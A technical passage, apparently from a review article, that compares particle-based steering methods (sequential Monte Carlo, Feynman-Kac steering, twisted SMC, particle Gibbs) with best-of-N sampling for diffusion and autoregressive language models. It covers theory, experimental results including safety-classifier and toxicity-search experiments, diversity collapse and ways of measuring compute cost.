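- The max potential, exp(λ · max(r_T, …, r_t)), depends on the particle's best score so far.
- The sum potential, exp(λ(r_T + … + r_t)), depends on the total of all its scores so far.

With the difference potential, the intermediate scores cancel in the product, leaving only the final score minus the starting one. The starting score has no effect if every particle begins from the same row of blanks. The other two potentials count scores repeatedly, so the potential at the final step must correct for this by equaling exp(λ · r(x₀)) divided by the product of all the earlier potentials.

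The table lists the previous and current scores of the four particles, and their weights under each potential at λ = 10. The previous scores are invented, and the max and sum columns assume each particle has only these two scores so far.

| Particle | Previous score | Current score | Difference | Max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.9 | 64.4% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
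| Third | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 23.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Effective sample size | | | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The difference potential gives the fourth particle more weight than the second, despite its much worse score, because the fourth has improved and the second has not. In theory this is fair, since the second particle's high score already led to extra copies of it in the previous round. But in a set of four, unlike a set of thousands, those copies may not exist. Singhal and colleagues point out a related problem: when scores have an upper limit, a particle that reaches it early cannot improve further, so later rounds give more weight to particles that are still improving. A safety classifier's probability has such a limit. The max potential avoids this problem and did best in their image tests, but it left the particles less varied.

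Since one step of a diffusion model changes little, Singhal and colleagues resample only at chosen intervals and set the potential to 1 at the other steps. This reduces the amount of scoring and gives the particles time to diverge. Mark and colleagues recommend steering less in the early steps, when scores are least reliable. With the sum potential, they often multiplied each score by a factor that grew over time. In one schedule with five rounds of resampling, the first score counts for 9% of the total and the last for 44%.

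### What the guarantee covers

If the potentials satisfy the product condition, the distribution of finished particles converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles goes to infinity. This holds for any of the three potentials and any method of scoring unfinished outputs, even a bad one. The guarantee therefore doesn't help in choosing between scorers, and it gives very little information about results with 4 or 8 particles.

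Later weights can correct a mistaken early score only if some of the underrated particles survive resampling. Suppose half the particles score 0.9 at some step and the other half score 0.3, but all of them will finish at 0.9. The sampler uses the difference potential with λ = 10, starting from a score of zero. With 10,000 particles, about 25 copies from the underrated half survive the resampling. When their scores rise to 0.9, each gets 403 times the weight of a particle from the other half, so together they again hold about half of the total weight. With four particles, two from each half, there is a 99% chance that neither underrated particle survives.

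Loula and colleagues cite a result that, when scores count only at the end, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the particles. For the safe conditional distribution, this is in line with the average number of draws that first-pass sampling needs, which is 20 for a prompt with 5% safe outputs. Resampling during generation can reduce the number of particles needed, but only if the intermediate scores are informative.

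The guarantee also applies to a particle drawn at random from the final set, with probability proportional to its weight. In their text experiments, Singhal and colleagues instead return the highest-scoring particle, so their method ends with best-of-N on the final set. This shifts the output towards higher scores than sampling from the tilted distribution would give. Mark and colleagues likewise say that the three potentials generally serve to find high-scoring regions rather than to reproduce the whole tilted distribution accurately.

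### Scoring a half-finished output

To score an unfinished draft, the sampler has to estimate how it will end. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, give the ideal intermediate score for the tilted distribution. In the notation used here it is

r(x_t) = (1/λ) · log E[ exp(λ · r(x₀)) | x_t ]

E is the average over all the ways the generator might finish the draft x_t. The ideal score can be well above the draft's average final score. If a draft has an even chance of finishing with a score of 1 or 0, its average final score is 0.5, but at λ = 10 the formula gives 0.93. The higher score makes sense when there are many particles, because later rounds can drop the bad endings, but with few particles there may be no good ending to keep. Singhal and colleagues mention a more cautious option, which is to use the 10th percentile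 of the possible final scores, so that a draft counts as good only if nearly all of its endings are good.

For the safe conditional distribution, the ideal weight is the probability that the finished output will pass the filter.

Computing any of these exactly would require considering every possible ending, so Singhal and colleagues use three approximations. The simplest applies an ordinary scorer to the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished output. This takes one scorer call per particle, but early estimates are averages over many possible outputs and may not resemble any of them.

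A second method samples several completions of each draft, scores them, and applies the formula above with an average over the samples in place of the exact average. With a text model that starts from blanks, the sampler can fill in all remaining blanks at once from the current predictions. This is quick, but the words may not fit together because each is chosen separately. Singhal and colleagues used 4 or 16 completions per draft. With 16 completions, eight particles and 50 rounds of scoring, one run needs 6,400 scores, whereas best-of-8 needs eight.

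The third method trains a scorer on unfinished outputs. The training data for SSD-LM, a text diffusion model that works with noisy word scores instead of blanks, came from 26,000 toxic and 26,000 non-toxic web texts with noise added. SSD-LM estimated each original text from its noisy version, and an existing toxicity classifier was fine-tuned to predict from that estimate whether the original was toxic, with separate versions for three ranges of noise. These tests steered toward toxic text to find rare failures. Reversing the sign of the score would steer away from it.

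### Hard constraints on a prefix

During generation, an autoregressive model has produced only a prefix, the text so far, but this is enough to check some rules. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a ban on words with more than five letters. A program can check after every token whether the text has broken the rule. The potential is 1 if the text can still satisfy the rule and 0 if it cannot, and the target is the safe conditional distribution with this rule as the filter.

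Token masking, which blocks forbidden tokens as they come up, distorts the result and can lead to dead ends. For example, a masked model limited to words of at most five letters continued "The Fed says" with "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The fragment "mortg" fits the limit, but its only natural completion, "mortgage", is too long.

Weights can correct this distortion. At each step, the sampler blocks the forbidden tokens and multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two openings, and allowed tokens have 10% of the next-token probability after the first and 100% after the second. Masking alone leaves the openings at 50% each. Weights of 0.1 and 1 change the shares to about 9% and 91%, which match the safe conditional distribution. A particle that reaches "mortg" would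 lose nearly all its weight at the next token, and resampling would probably replace it.

The sampler could also let the model write freely and give a weight of zero to any particle that breaks the rule. With unlimited particles, both versions reach the same distribution. With only a few, masking with weights usually works better because no particle's weight drops to zero, whereas free writing can leave the sampler with no usable particles. As a general rule of thumb, Lew and colleagues recommend extending particles in a way that makes the weights vary as little as possible.

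Their sampler also avoids duplicates when it resamples. Each unfinished particle produces several extensions (three in their tests), and the sampler cuts this larger set back to N. It always keeps the extensions with the largest weights and picks the rest at random, adjusting the weights to keep the estimates unbiased. This resembles beam search, a standard method that also keeps several partial texts, but beam search looks for the single most probable text, which tends to favor very short ones. With a wide beam, the example ended as "The Fed says no". The model gives this completion a probability of about 1 in 125,000, but any particular longer completion is even less likely.

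Running each particle through a language model separately would repeat a lot of work, because copies start with the same text. Lew and colleagues avoid this by storing the texts in a tree that branches where particles diverge. The tree also stores the model's internal results for each token, which do not change as an autoregressive model adds more text. The model therefore processes each shared opening only once, and copying a particle requires no recalculation.

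Unfortunately, harmfulness is not like word length. A safe continuation nearly always exists, so the sampler needs to know how likely one is.

### Learned look-ahead functions

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a neural network to estimate a look-ahead function, which statisticians call a twist. For a prefix of t tokens, the ideal twist ψ_t is proportional to the average final potential over all the ways the model might continue. It is also proportional to the average of the ideal twist over the possible next tokens, so an error near the end of a text can affect the estimates for earlier prefixes.

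If the language model itself extends the particles, a particle's weight at each step is

ψ_t(prefix with the new token) / ψ_{t−1}(prefix without it)

This is the difference potential again, with log ψ in place of λr. The true score replaces the twist at the last step, so a poorly trained twist makes the sampler inefficient but does not change its target distribution.

Training contrasts prefixes from the target distribution with prefixes from the distribution that the current twist implies. Each update raises the twist on the first set and lowers it on the second, until the two distributions match. If target examples are too rare to find by drawing and filtering samples, the method uses weighted particles instead.

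A good twist can also help choose the next token. The sampler multiplies the model's probability for each token by the twist's value for the resulting prefix, then draws from the result. Zhao and colleagues tested the twist for both resampling and choosing tokens, using a small model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic, which can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary draws to find. Weighting complete stories at the end generally found none. Resampling with the learned twist came close to the target distribution but needed many particles. Using the twist to help choose tokens took orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, so nearly all the benefit in that version came from the trained network.

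It is a stretch to call this "training-free", because someone has to train a new network. The twist also estimates how one particular generator will continue, so it doesn't automatically transfer to another, whereas a safety classifier can score text from any model. Using a twist to choose tokens also serves much the same purpose as fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared single samples from their method with samples from a model trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On a version of the toxic-story task, the KL divergence from the method to the target was 1.11 for the twist and 0.98 for PPO. In the opposite direction, from the target to the method, it was 1.07 for the twist and 1.32 for PPO. A paper that uses twisted sequential Monte Carlo as a baseline should include the training in that baseline's budget.

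The same work gives a partial answer to how well a small number of particles performs. If the sampler resamples at every step, the product of the average weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, the constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to one, for any number of particles, although the estimate may be very noisy. A researcher with at least one exact sample from the target can estimate both a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The gap between them bounds how far the sampler's output can be from the target, so the researcher can check a set of 4 or 8 particles directly instead of relying on a theorem about infinitely many.

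### Programmed checks

Loula and colleagues avoid training a twist by writing programs that check partial outputs. They divide the checks by how much computation they need. A fast check, such as whether a database query is grammatical, can test every possible next token, so they use it as a mask with the weight correction of Lew and colleagues. They apply a slow check, such as running half-written code on a test case, only to the token or line the model produced, and use the result to change the particle's weight.

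The experiments tested this on four tasks with 10 particles, using versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. The table compares the plain model with two versions that use all the weights and checks. One applies the weights only to complete outputs, and the other also resamples during generation. Most scores are accuracy, but the molecule score measures how similar the generated molecules are to known drugs.

| Task | Plain model | Weights at the end | With resampling |
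|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planning goal | 0.063 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data science code | 0.213 | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

Resampling helped on three of the four tasks. For database queries, the grammar and the weights had already produced nearly all the improvement.

For data science code, the sampler waits until every particle has completed a line before comparing them, because half a line is hard to judge and particles cut off at different points are hard to compare. For ordinary prose, it could wait until every particle has completed a sentence.

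These tasks suit particle steering unusually well because an error in the third line of a program remains an error whatever comes next. Loula and colleagues require that a potential that gives zero to a prefix also give zero to every text that begins with that prefix. A safety filter violates this condition if it gives zero to a suspicious opening that could still lead to a text the filter accepts. The sampler then can't produce those texts, however many particles it uses. Giving such openings a low but positive weight avoids this problem, which is one advantage of the exponential potentials in Feynman-Kac steering.

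### Repeated passes

All these samplers go through the text once, and a good draft dropped early is gone for good. Dang and colleagues make several passes, using a method called particle Gibbs. It works like this:

1. Generate one complete output and keep its whole history, from the first step to the last. This is the reference.
2. Run particle steering with k particles, one of which replays the reference. Resampling may copy the reference but can never remove it.
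3. Choose one of the k finished particles at random, according to weight, as the new reference.
4. Repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of passes.

The results converge to the tilted distribution as the number of passes grows, even with only two particles per pass, if the intermediate scores are exact. More passes take longer but don't require more memory, which is useful when a graphics card can hold only a few particles.

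On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B answered 93.25% correctly using two passes with eight particles, and 92.32% using one pass of ordinary particle steering with 16. A variant that stops as soon as the score passes a threshold reached 90.07% with an average of 2.9 particles, while ordinary steering reached 88.55% with four. The variant's gain comes partly from using little compute on easy problems, as first-pass sampling does.

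Reserving a place for the reference is a significant drawback when there are very few particles. Dang and colleagues also tried to make a small diffusion model produce toxic text. With a single pass of four particles, every version of their method succeeded at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for best-of-4. With 16 particles, the versions succeeded 27% to 91% of the time, compared with 11% for best-of-16.

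*Rollout Roulette* (2025) uses particle Gibbs with autoregressive models. In each round, the probability of selecting a particle depends on its full current score, not on the change since the previous round. The method therefore counts the score repeatedly when a text scores well throughout, and without a final correction it does not target the distribution tilted by the final score.

Some variants use the generator's own signals instead of a separate scorer. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one that raised the average score of the diffusion model Dream-7B on four benchmarks from 51.9 with one particle to 56.4 with four. For LLaDA-1.5, the average rose from 49.3 to 52.1, although on GSM8K two particles did better than three or four. These signals may help with mathematics and coding, but they can't replace a safety scorer, because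 a model can be as confident in a harmful answer as in a harmless one.

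## When does steering during generation beat selecting at the end?

Steering can help most when acceptable outputs are rare and early scores reliably identify promising drafts. If most outputs are acceptable, a few independent samples are enough. If the early scores are wrong, steering can do worse than best-of-N because it discards drafts that would have turned out well.

### Why rare targets defeat independent draws

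Best-of-N can only return something that the generator happened to draw. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws it takes to represent one distribution with weighted samples from another. The answer is roughly

n ≈ exp( KL(target ‖ generator) )

The method nearly always fails with far fewer draws than this threshold and nearly always works with far more. For a pass/fail filter, the threshold equals the average number of draws in first-pass sampling, which is 20 if 5% of outputs pass and about 330 if 0.3% pass.

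Long outputs can require many more draws because the divergence tends to grow with length. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with a fair coin and a biased one. Suppose a text consists of yes/no choices, the generator makes each one at random, and the target gets each one right 90% of the time. Each choice adds 0.37 nats to the divergence. The formula then gives about 40 draws for 10 choices, 1,600 for 20, and 10 quadrillion for 100.

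The threshold is less sharp for the tilted distribution because outputs have different weights. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorems of Chatterjee and Diaconis account for this variation, although their main formula does not. Best-of-N may need fewer draws than the formula gives, because it only has to find one good output, not represent the whole target distribution.

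It is hard to tell from a sample alone that it is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against using the variance among the draws to judge whether there are enough. For example, if eight drafts all miss the target, their weights may be almost equal, which would make the effective sample size close to eight.

### How steering gets around the problem

Steering can split one very unlikely event into several likelier ones. Suppose a text has ten sentences, each with an independent 50% chance of being safe, and the text is safe only if all ten are. On average, one text in 1,024 is safe, so best-of-8 finds a safe one 0.8% of the time. Now suppose a perfect scorer checks eight particles after every sentence and replaces the failures with copies of the survivors. Steering then fails only if all eight particles fail at the same sentence, a 1-in-256 chance each time, so it produces a safe text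 96% of the time. Both methods write 80 sentences, but best-of-N would need about 3,300 texts to match that success rate.

The example depends on a scorer that catches every bad sentence as soon as it appears. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyzes how accurate the intermediate scores must be. It measures accuracy by Bellman error, the mismatch between a draft's score and the scores of its possible next steps. The paper proves that sequential Monte Carlo takes time polynomial in the number of steps, T, if the scorer's Bellman error is at most about 1/T. Without intermediate guidance, sampling from the tilted distribution can take time exponential in T.

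The limit shrinks with T because errors compound. If each of 100 steps distorts the weights by 1%, the total distortion is at most a factor of 2.7. At 10% per step, it can reach a factor of nearly 14,000. The paper also proves an exponential lower bound for samplers that use an approximate scorer, so having an intermediate score is not enough. A single guided particle cannot sample the target to arbitrary accuracy unless the scorer is perfect, because there are no other particles to correct its errors.

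These guarantees also assume a correct algorithm. Nested sequential Monte Carlo tries several possible next steps for each particle. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, 2026) identifies errors in earlier formulations of this method, and these errors bias the final estimates.

The programmed checks of Loula and colleagues come close to this favorable case. On three of the four tasks, their sampler with resampling outperformed weighting at the end while using a tenth as many particles. On the other task, it did so with a fifth as many. For database queries, one of the three, the two methods performed almost equally at ten particles, so the tenfold difference in particles probably reflects how little extra particles helped.

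### The search for rare toxic text

In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, steering had its largest advantage when they searched for toxic text, an example of a rare failure. Only 0.3% of ordinary samples from the masked diffusion model MDLM counted as toxic. They generated 20 continuations of each of 15 prompts, repeated this with three random seeds, and measured toxicity with both the classifier that guided the search and a held-out one.

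| Method | Toxic, steering classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Best-of-4 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Four particles | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| Eight particles | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| Eight particles, more completions per draft | 64.7% | 51.7% |

Steering with eight particles produced toxic text 14 times as often as best-of-8 according to the steering classifier, and 4.5 times as often according to the held-out one. The held-out figure is the better guide, because a search can exploit errors in the classifier that guides it. Similarly, in the last row, scoring 16 possible completions of each draft instead of 4 added 11 percentage points on the steering classifier but only 3 on the held-out one.

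At 0.3% per draw, best-of-N would need about 250 draws to reach 53.4%. That estimate is rough because the 0.3% rate comes from only three toxic texts out of about 900. The best-of-8 result suggests a rate nearer 0.5%, which would lower the estimate to about 160 draws. Steering also used many more classifier calls.

Particle steering had a smaller but still large advantage on SSD-LM, the other text diffusion model in the experiment. On the held-out classifier, best-of-8 reached 8.1% and steering with eight particles reached 29.7%.

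Steering must have gained from differences between drafts that were not yet toxic, such as a hostile tone that made toxic language more likely later. Rarity alone does not explain these results. If toxicity came from a single phrase that could appear at any moment without warning, all the drafts would have equal scores until it appeared. Copying one draft instead of another would not improve the odds, so eight particles would do no better than best-of-8.

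#### Why suppressing a common attribute is different

Steering MDLM away from toxicity would be much easier, because 99.7% of its outputs are already non-toxic. The divergence between the generator and the target would be 0.003 nats, compared with 5.8 when searching for toxic outputs. With a perfect filter and the same toxicity rate on every prompt, best-of-2 would return a toxic output about once in 100,000 attempts, so the choice between best-of-N and steering would hardly matter.

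Steering during generation would have little advantage over selecting at the end even if the unwanted attribute were common, as long as it wasn't dominant. At an unsafe rate of 42%, best-of-8 with a perfect filter fails only about 0.1% of the time. If the filter is imperfect, its errors set a minimum failure rate, and sampling the same pass/fail target more efficiently cannot lower it.

The closest safety equivalent of the toxicity search is a prompt that almost always produces an unsafe answer, because the safe answer is then the rare target. A benchmark may contain few such prompts, so an average over the whole benchmark can hide any advantage steering has on them.

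### Smaller gains in fluency and image quality

Singhal and colleagues also steered text towards fluency, using three scorers. Two measured perplexity, one with the language model GPT-2 and the other with a model of three-word sequences (trigrams). Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a lower value usually means more fluent text. The third was a classifier trained to recognize grammatically acceptable sentences. The table gives the measure that each scorer targeted, and a larger version of GPT-2 calculated the perplexity values.

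| Generator and scorer | Measure | Best-of-4 | Four particles | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, GPT-2 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 13.6 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| SSD-LM, trigrams | Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.9 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| SSD-LM, grammar | Acceptability (higher is better) | 93.8 | 95.7 | 97.2 |
| MDLM, GPT-2 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 55.5 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| MDLM, trigrams | Perplexity (lower is better) | 52.1 | 40.3 | 45.9 |
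| MDLM, grammar | Acceptability (higher is better) | 59.4 | 69.8 | 73.1 |

Four particles beat best-of-4 in all six cases, but best-of-8 beat four particles in four of them. The paper's summary says that steering SSD-LM outperforms best-of-N with twice as many particles, but the table shows this only for the GPT-2 scorer, where the margin is small. Whether best-of-8 takes more time than steering four particles depends on how long scoring takes.

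For images, best-of-4 achieved most of steering's gain on each of the four models tested. On the prompt-following test GenEval, SDXL scored 0.557 with one draw, 0.635 with best-of-4 and 0.649 with four-particle steering, so best-of-4 achieved about 85% of steering's improvement. The share was 77% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 97% for version 1.4. With version 2.1, best-of-4 scored higher than three-particle steering, at 0.617 compared with 0.599.

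Best-of-4 would have scored about 0.96 on GenEval if all prompts were equally hard for SDXL and the scorer always ranked a correct image first when there was one. The actual score was much lower, so some prompts rarely produced a correct image, the scorer ranked incorrect images above correct ones, or both. The scorer was ImageReward, a model of human preferences, which does not measure the same thing as GenEval. This mismatch also affects steering with ImageReward.

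### When early scores mislead

A bad scorer affects best-of-N only in the final selection among finished drafts. In particle steering, it can also remove unfinished drafts that would have ranked highest under a good final score.

Suppose that 5% of a generator's answers to a prompt are safe. Halfway through, 10% of drafts are promising and have a 45% chance of ending safely, while the rest have a chance of about 0.6%. The sampler resamples once, at that point, replacing all eight particles with copies of the highest-scoring draft. A perfect filter then checks the finished answers.

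| Method | Chance of finding a safe answer |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 34% |
| Steering, always picks a promising draft if there is one | 58% |
| Steering, picks a draft at random | 14% |

With these numbers, the scorer must pick a promising draft in about 54% of the sets that contain one for steering to match best-of-8. A score does damage when it strongly favors the wrong particles. An uninformative score is harmless if it gives every particle nearly the same weight and the sampler skips resampling.

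Singhal and colleagues found a similar effect in their image experiments. They compared resampling in only the first third of generation with resampling across most of it, and used ImageReward to score the best of the four final images in each case.

| Model | Best-of-4 | Early resampling only | Resampling throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.927 |
| SDXL | 1.236 | 1.186 | 1.298 |

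With early resampling only, steering scored lower than best-of-4, even on the scorer used to steer it. Steering could also score lower when resampling gave less weight to the scores. With λ = 1 instead of 10 and resampling throughout, the best of four particles from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.826, compared with 0.888 for best-of-4. Resampling still copied and dropped images at random, but the scores had less influence on which ones survived.

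Better intermediate scores improve steering substantially. Singhal and colleagues measured how well scores for unfinished SSD-LM drafts correlated with scores for the finished texts, then tested a classifier trained on noisy drafts. With eight particles, the trained classifier raised the share of toxic text from 29.7% to 38.0% on the held-out measure. When they steered an image model towards particular object categories using the difference potential, a classifier trained on noisy images raised the average probability of the right category from 0.59 to 0.88. Part of that gain came from better gradients, because the same classifier also guided each denoising step.

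Adding particles can still help more than improving the scores. On SSD-LM with four particles, using the trained classifier raised the rate from 14.0% to 19.6%, while keeping the ordinary classifier and doubling to eight particles raised it to 29.7%.

Language models that write from left to right have the same problem with early scores. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematical reasoning guided by process reward models, which score a solution step by step. It found that these models often give overconfident scores early on, so a few partial solutions come to dominate the set. The problem is worst with small compute budgets. One of the paper's remedies monitors the set's diversity and evens out the selection probabilities when diversity falls.

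*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) constructs problems on which every "myopic" particle filter with at most N particles must fail. At certain steps, the sampler has to choose a token before it has any information about which one is right. If all the particles take the same token, they all depend on one guess. If they split, fewer remain on the correct branch, and the same choice comes up again later. The proof repeats this argument until the correct branch has only one particle, which cannot avoid a large error. This is a worst-case result, and real prompts may be easier, but it shows that no fixed number of particles can make up for missing information in every case.

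A request with both harmless and harmful readings could create a mild version of this problem. The opening sentences may fit either a harmless or a harmful answer, so a safety score at that point would be based on little evidence. Delaying the first resampling step would help, but would leave fewer steps in which steering could improve the result.

### When copying narrows the search

Even with reasonable scores, repeated copying can leave the sampler with many particles that hold nearly the same text. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured this in two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, by counting how many of 16 starting particles still had descendants at the end. On GSM8K, the average was 5.2 for LLaDA-1.5 and 1.06 for Dream-7B. Dream-7B's 16 finished outputs contained only 1.2 different texts on average.

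Part of the loss is due to chance. If 16 particles have equal weights, one round of ordinary random resampling eliminates about 36% of them on average. The samplers in these tests avoided that by resampling only when the effective sample size fell below eight. But each particle's weight was the product of the model's confidence in every token it had filled in, and the sampler compared particles only after each block of 32 tokens, so small differences in confidence compounded. After one block, a particle with a typical confidence of 0.95 per token has 5.6 times the weight of one at 0.90.

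The remedy changes the resampling but not the scoring. It first raises any weight below 1/16 of the largest weight to that level. It then applies Chopthin, an existing procedure that splits the heaviest particles into copies, randomly removes some of the lightest, and leaves those in between unchanged. The remaining particles have unequal weights, but the largest weight is at most about 5.8 times the smallest. Ordinary resampling drops more particles because it makes all the weights equal.

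The next table gives the results on GSM8K. A separate reward model chose the final answer from the 16 particles.

| Measure | LLaDA-1.5, ordinary | LLaDA-1.5, remedy | Dream-7B, ordinary | Dream-7B, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting particles with descendants | 5.2 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Different final outputs | 7.8 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Problems with a correct particle | 90.8% | 94.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% |
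| Final accuracy | 88.2% | 90.5% | 78.2% | 86.7% |

Across four mathematics and coding benchmarks and two kinds of scoring, the remedy raised the share of problems with a correct particle in all 12 settings. It raised final accuracy in 11, although the 95% intervals for 6 of the 12 accuracy differences included zero. For Dream-7B, most of the benefit came from raising the low weights, since Chopthin alone left just 1.1 starting particles with descendants on GSM8K. Raising those weights also changes the target distribution, so the method preserves more distinct candidates but loses some theoretical accuracy.

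These experiments measure the damage from collapse, not steering's advantage over best-of-16. Independent draws never lose a lineage, so steering has to produce better drafts to make up for collapse. Collapse matters most when the final scorer is much better than the intermediate ones, because even a perfect final filter adds almost nothing if all 16 outputs are nearly identical.

#### Good averages, similar outputs

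Singhal and colleagues' image results show the same trade-off. Four steered images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average ImageReward score of 0.891, about the same as the best of four independent images (0.888). But steering made the images nearly identical, lowering a measure of their diversity from 0.318 to 0.087.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that a set of K particles reliably provides only one high-quality output, or a few at most, and that sequential Monte Carlo has to reduce diversity to raise the reward. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that returns one answer, but K particles are not equivalent to K independent draws for a user who wants several alternatives.

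The entropy reported in tests of text generation usually reflects the variety of words within each text. It can detect a text that repeats itself, but not a set of varied texts that are nearly the same as one another, so a small drop in entropy doesn't show that diversity across texts survives. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the method cut MDLM's perplexity from 46.8 to 25.8 on texts of 1,024 tokens, while entropy fell only from 5.33 to 5.15. Ahmadi and colleagues were using this method as their ordinary sampler when they found that only 1.06 of 16 starting particles had descendants.

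#### Giving copies room to change

Copies of a particle made near the end of generation have little time to diverge. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues, 2026) therefore stops resampling for the last 5% of steps when generating protein sequences. In the paper's comparison, Feynman-Kac steering reduced a measure of sequence diversity from 0.77 to 0.62. The paper's own method, which also adjusts how each particle takes its next step, reduced it to 0.71 and achieved a higher reward.

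Masked diffusion makes the problem worse because a standard sampler never revises a token after filling it in, so every copy keeps the choices it inherits. *Multi-Property Feynman-Kac Steering of Crystal Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the same limitation in models that design crystals, where the fixed choices are chemical elements instead of words. During part of generation, its sampler erases each chosen element with a probability of up to 10% per step and lets the model choose again. It fills in blanks slightly faster so that the design still finishes on schedule. Text models could use the same approach, but a draft that passed an early safety check could become unsafe when the model rewrites part of it, so the finished text would need another check.

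## How is the cost of each method measured?

Most comparisons so far have given best-of-N and particle steering the same number of candidates. That makes their costs equal only if scoring adds no cost, because steering scores each candidate many times and best-of-N scores it once. Researchers measure cost in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which method does better in a comparison.

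### Six measures

| Measure | What it counts | Useful for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of function evaluations (NFE) | Forward passes through the generator | How well does a method use a fixed number of generator steps? |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic operations, including the scorer's | How much calculation does the method need on any hardware? |
| Latency | Time from a request to its answer | How long does the user wait? |
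| Throughput | Requests completed per second on given hardware | How many users can a server handle? |
| Accelerator-hours | Number of GPUs (or similar chips) multiplied by hours of use | How much will it cost to run? |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment | Does the method fit on the hardware? |

NFE is popular because it is the same on every machine. One evaluation is usually one token for an autoregressive model and one round of noise removal for a diffusion model. The count is well suited to deciding how to spend generator steps. For example, Singhal and colleagues gave the text diffusion model SSD-LM ten times as many steps per text, which lowered its perplexity from 23.2 to 18.8. The earlier results with the GPT-2 scorer, 13.6 for best-of-4 and 11.0 for four particles, took less than half as many steps. (GPT-2 closely resembles the larger version that measured perplexity,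 so the true gains may be smaller.)

However, NFE usually leaves out the scorer, and it counts a pass through a small generator the same as a pass through a large one. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses FLOPs instead to compare image generators with 212 million to 3.4 billion parameters. It found that a 530-million-parameter model with a large best-of-N budget could outperform the largest model with a small budget.

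A FLOP count can include the scorer, but it is a poor guide to running time. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a generator with 8 billion parameters writes a 500-token answer, and a classifier of the same size scores it. Generating and scoring each take about 8 trillion operations, so scoring doubles the total FLOPs, though it adds nothing to the NFE. It also takes a small fraction of the time, because the classifier reads the whole answer in a single pass, while the generator makes 500 passes one after another.

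A method can have lower latency than another and still use more accelerator-hours. Singhal and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.1, steered with four particles, beats a single image from the larger SDXL on GenEval and takes less time, 9.1 seconds compared with 11.5. But the steered run uses two GPUs, so the operator pays for 18.2 GPU-seconds instead of 11.5. On one GPU, the same run takes 17.4 seconds.

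### A simple model of elapsed time

Suppose one device handles the candidates one after another. The generator takes T steps per output, each step lasts c seconds, and each score takes v seconds. Best-of-N then takes

N · (T·c + v)

Particle steering with k particles and R rounds of scoring, including the round on the finished outputs, takes

k · (T·c + R·v)

For the same number of candidates, steering takes k · (R − 1) · v longer than best-of-N sampling. The table gives the results for four candidates, 100 steps of 20 milliseconds each, and 100 milliseconds per score.

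| Method | Time | NFE | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 8.4 s | 400 | 4 |
| Four particles, 5 rounds | 10.0 s | 400 | 20 |
| Four particles, 50 rounds | 28.0 s | 400 | 200 |

The NFE is the same in every row, but steering with 50 rounds takes 28 seconds, more than three times as long as best-of-4. Best-of-N could generate and score 13 outputs in that time, so an equal-time comparison would match four particles against best-of-13. With five rounds, steering takes only 1.6 seconds longer than best-of-4, too little time to generate and score a fifth output.

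Counting each scorer call as one evaluation only partly fixes this. The totals become 404, 420 and 600, so steering with 50 rounds appears to need about 50% more compute than best-of-4, although it takes 233% more time. One score takes as long as five generator steps, so each call would have to count as five evaluations for the totals to match the elapsed time.

Speeding up the generator reduces best-of-N's running time by a larger proportion than steering's. If each step takes 10 milliseconds instead of 20, best-of-4 takes 4.4 seconds and steering with 50 rounds takes 24 seconds, so the ratio of steering time to best-of-4 time rises from 3.3 to 5.5.

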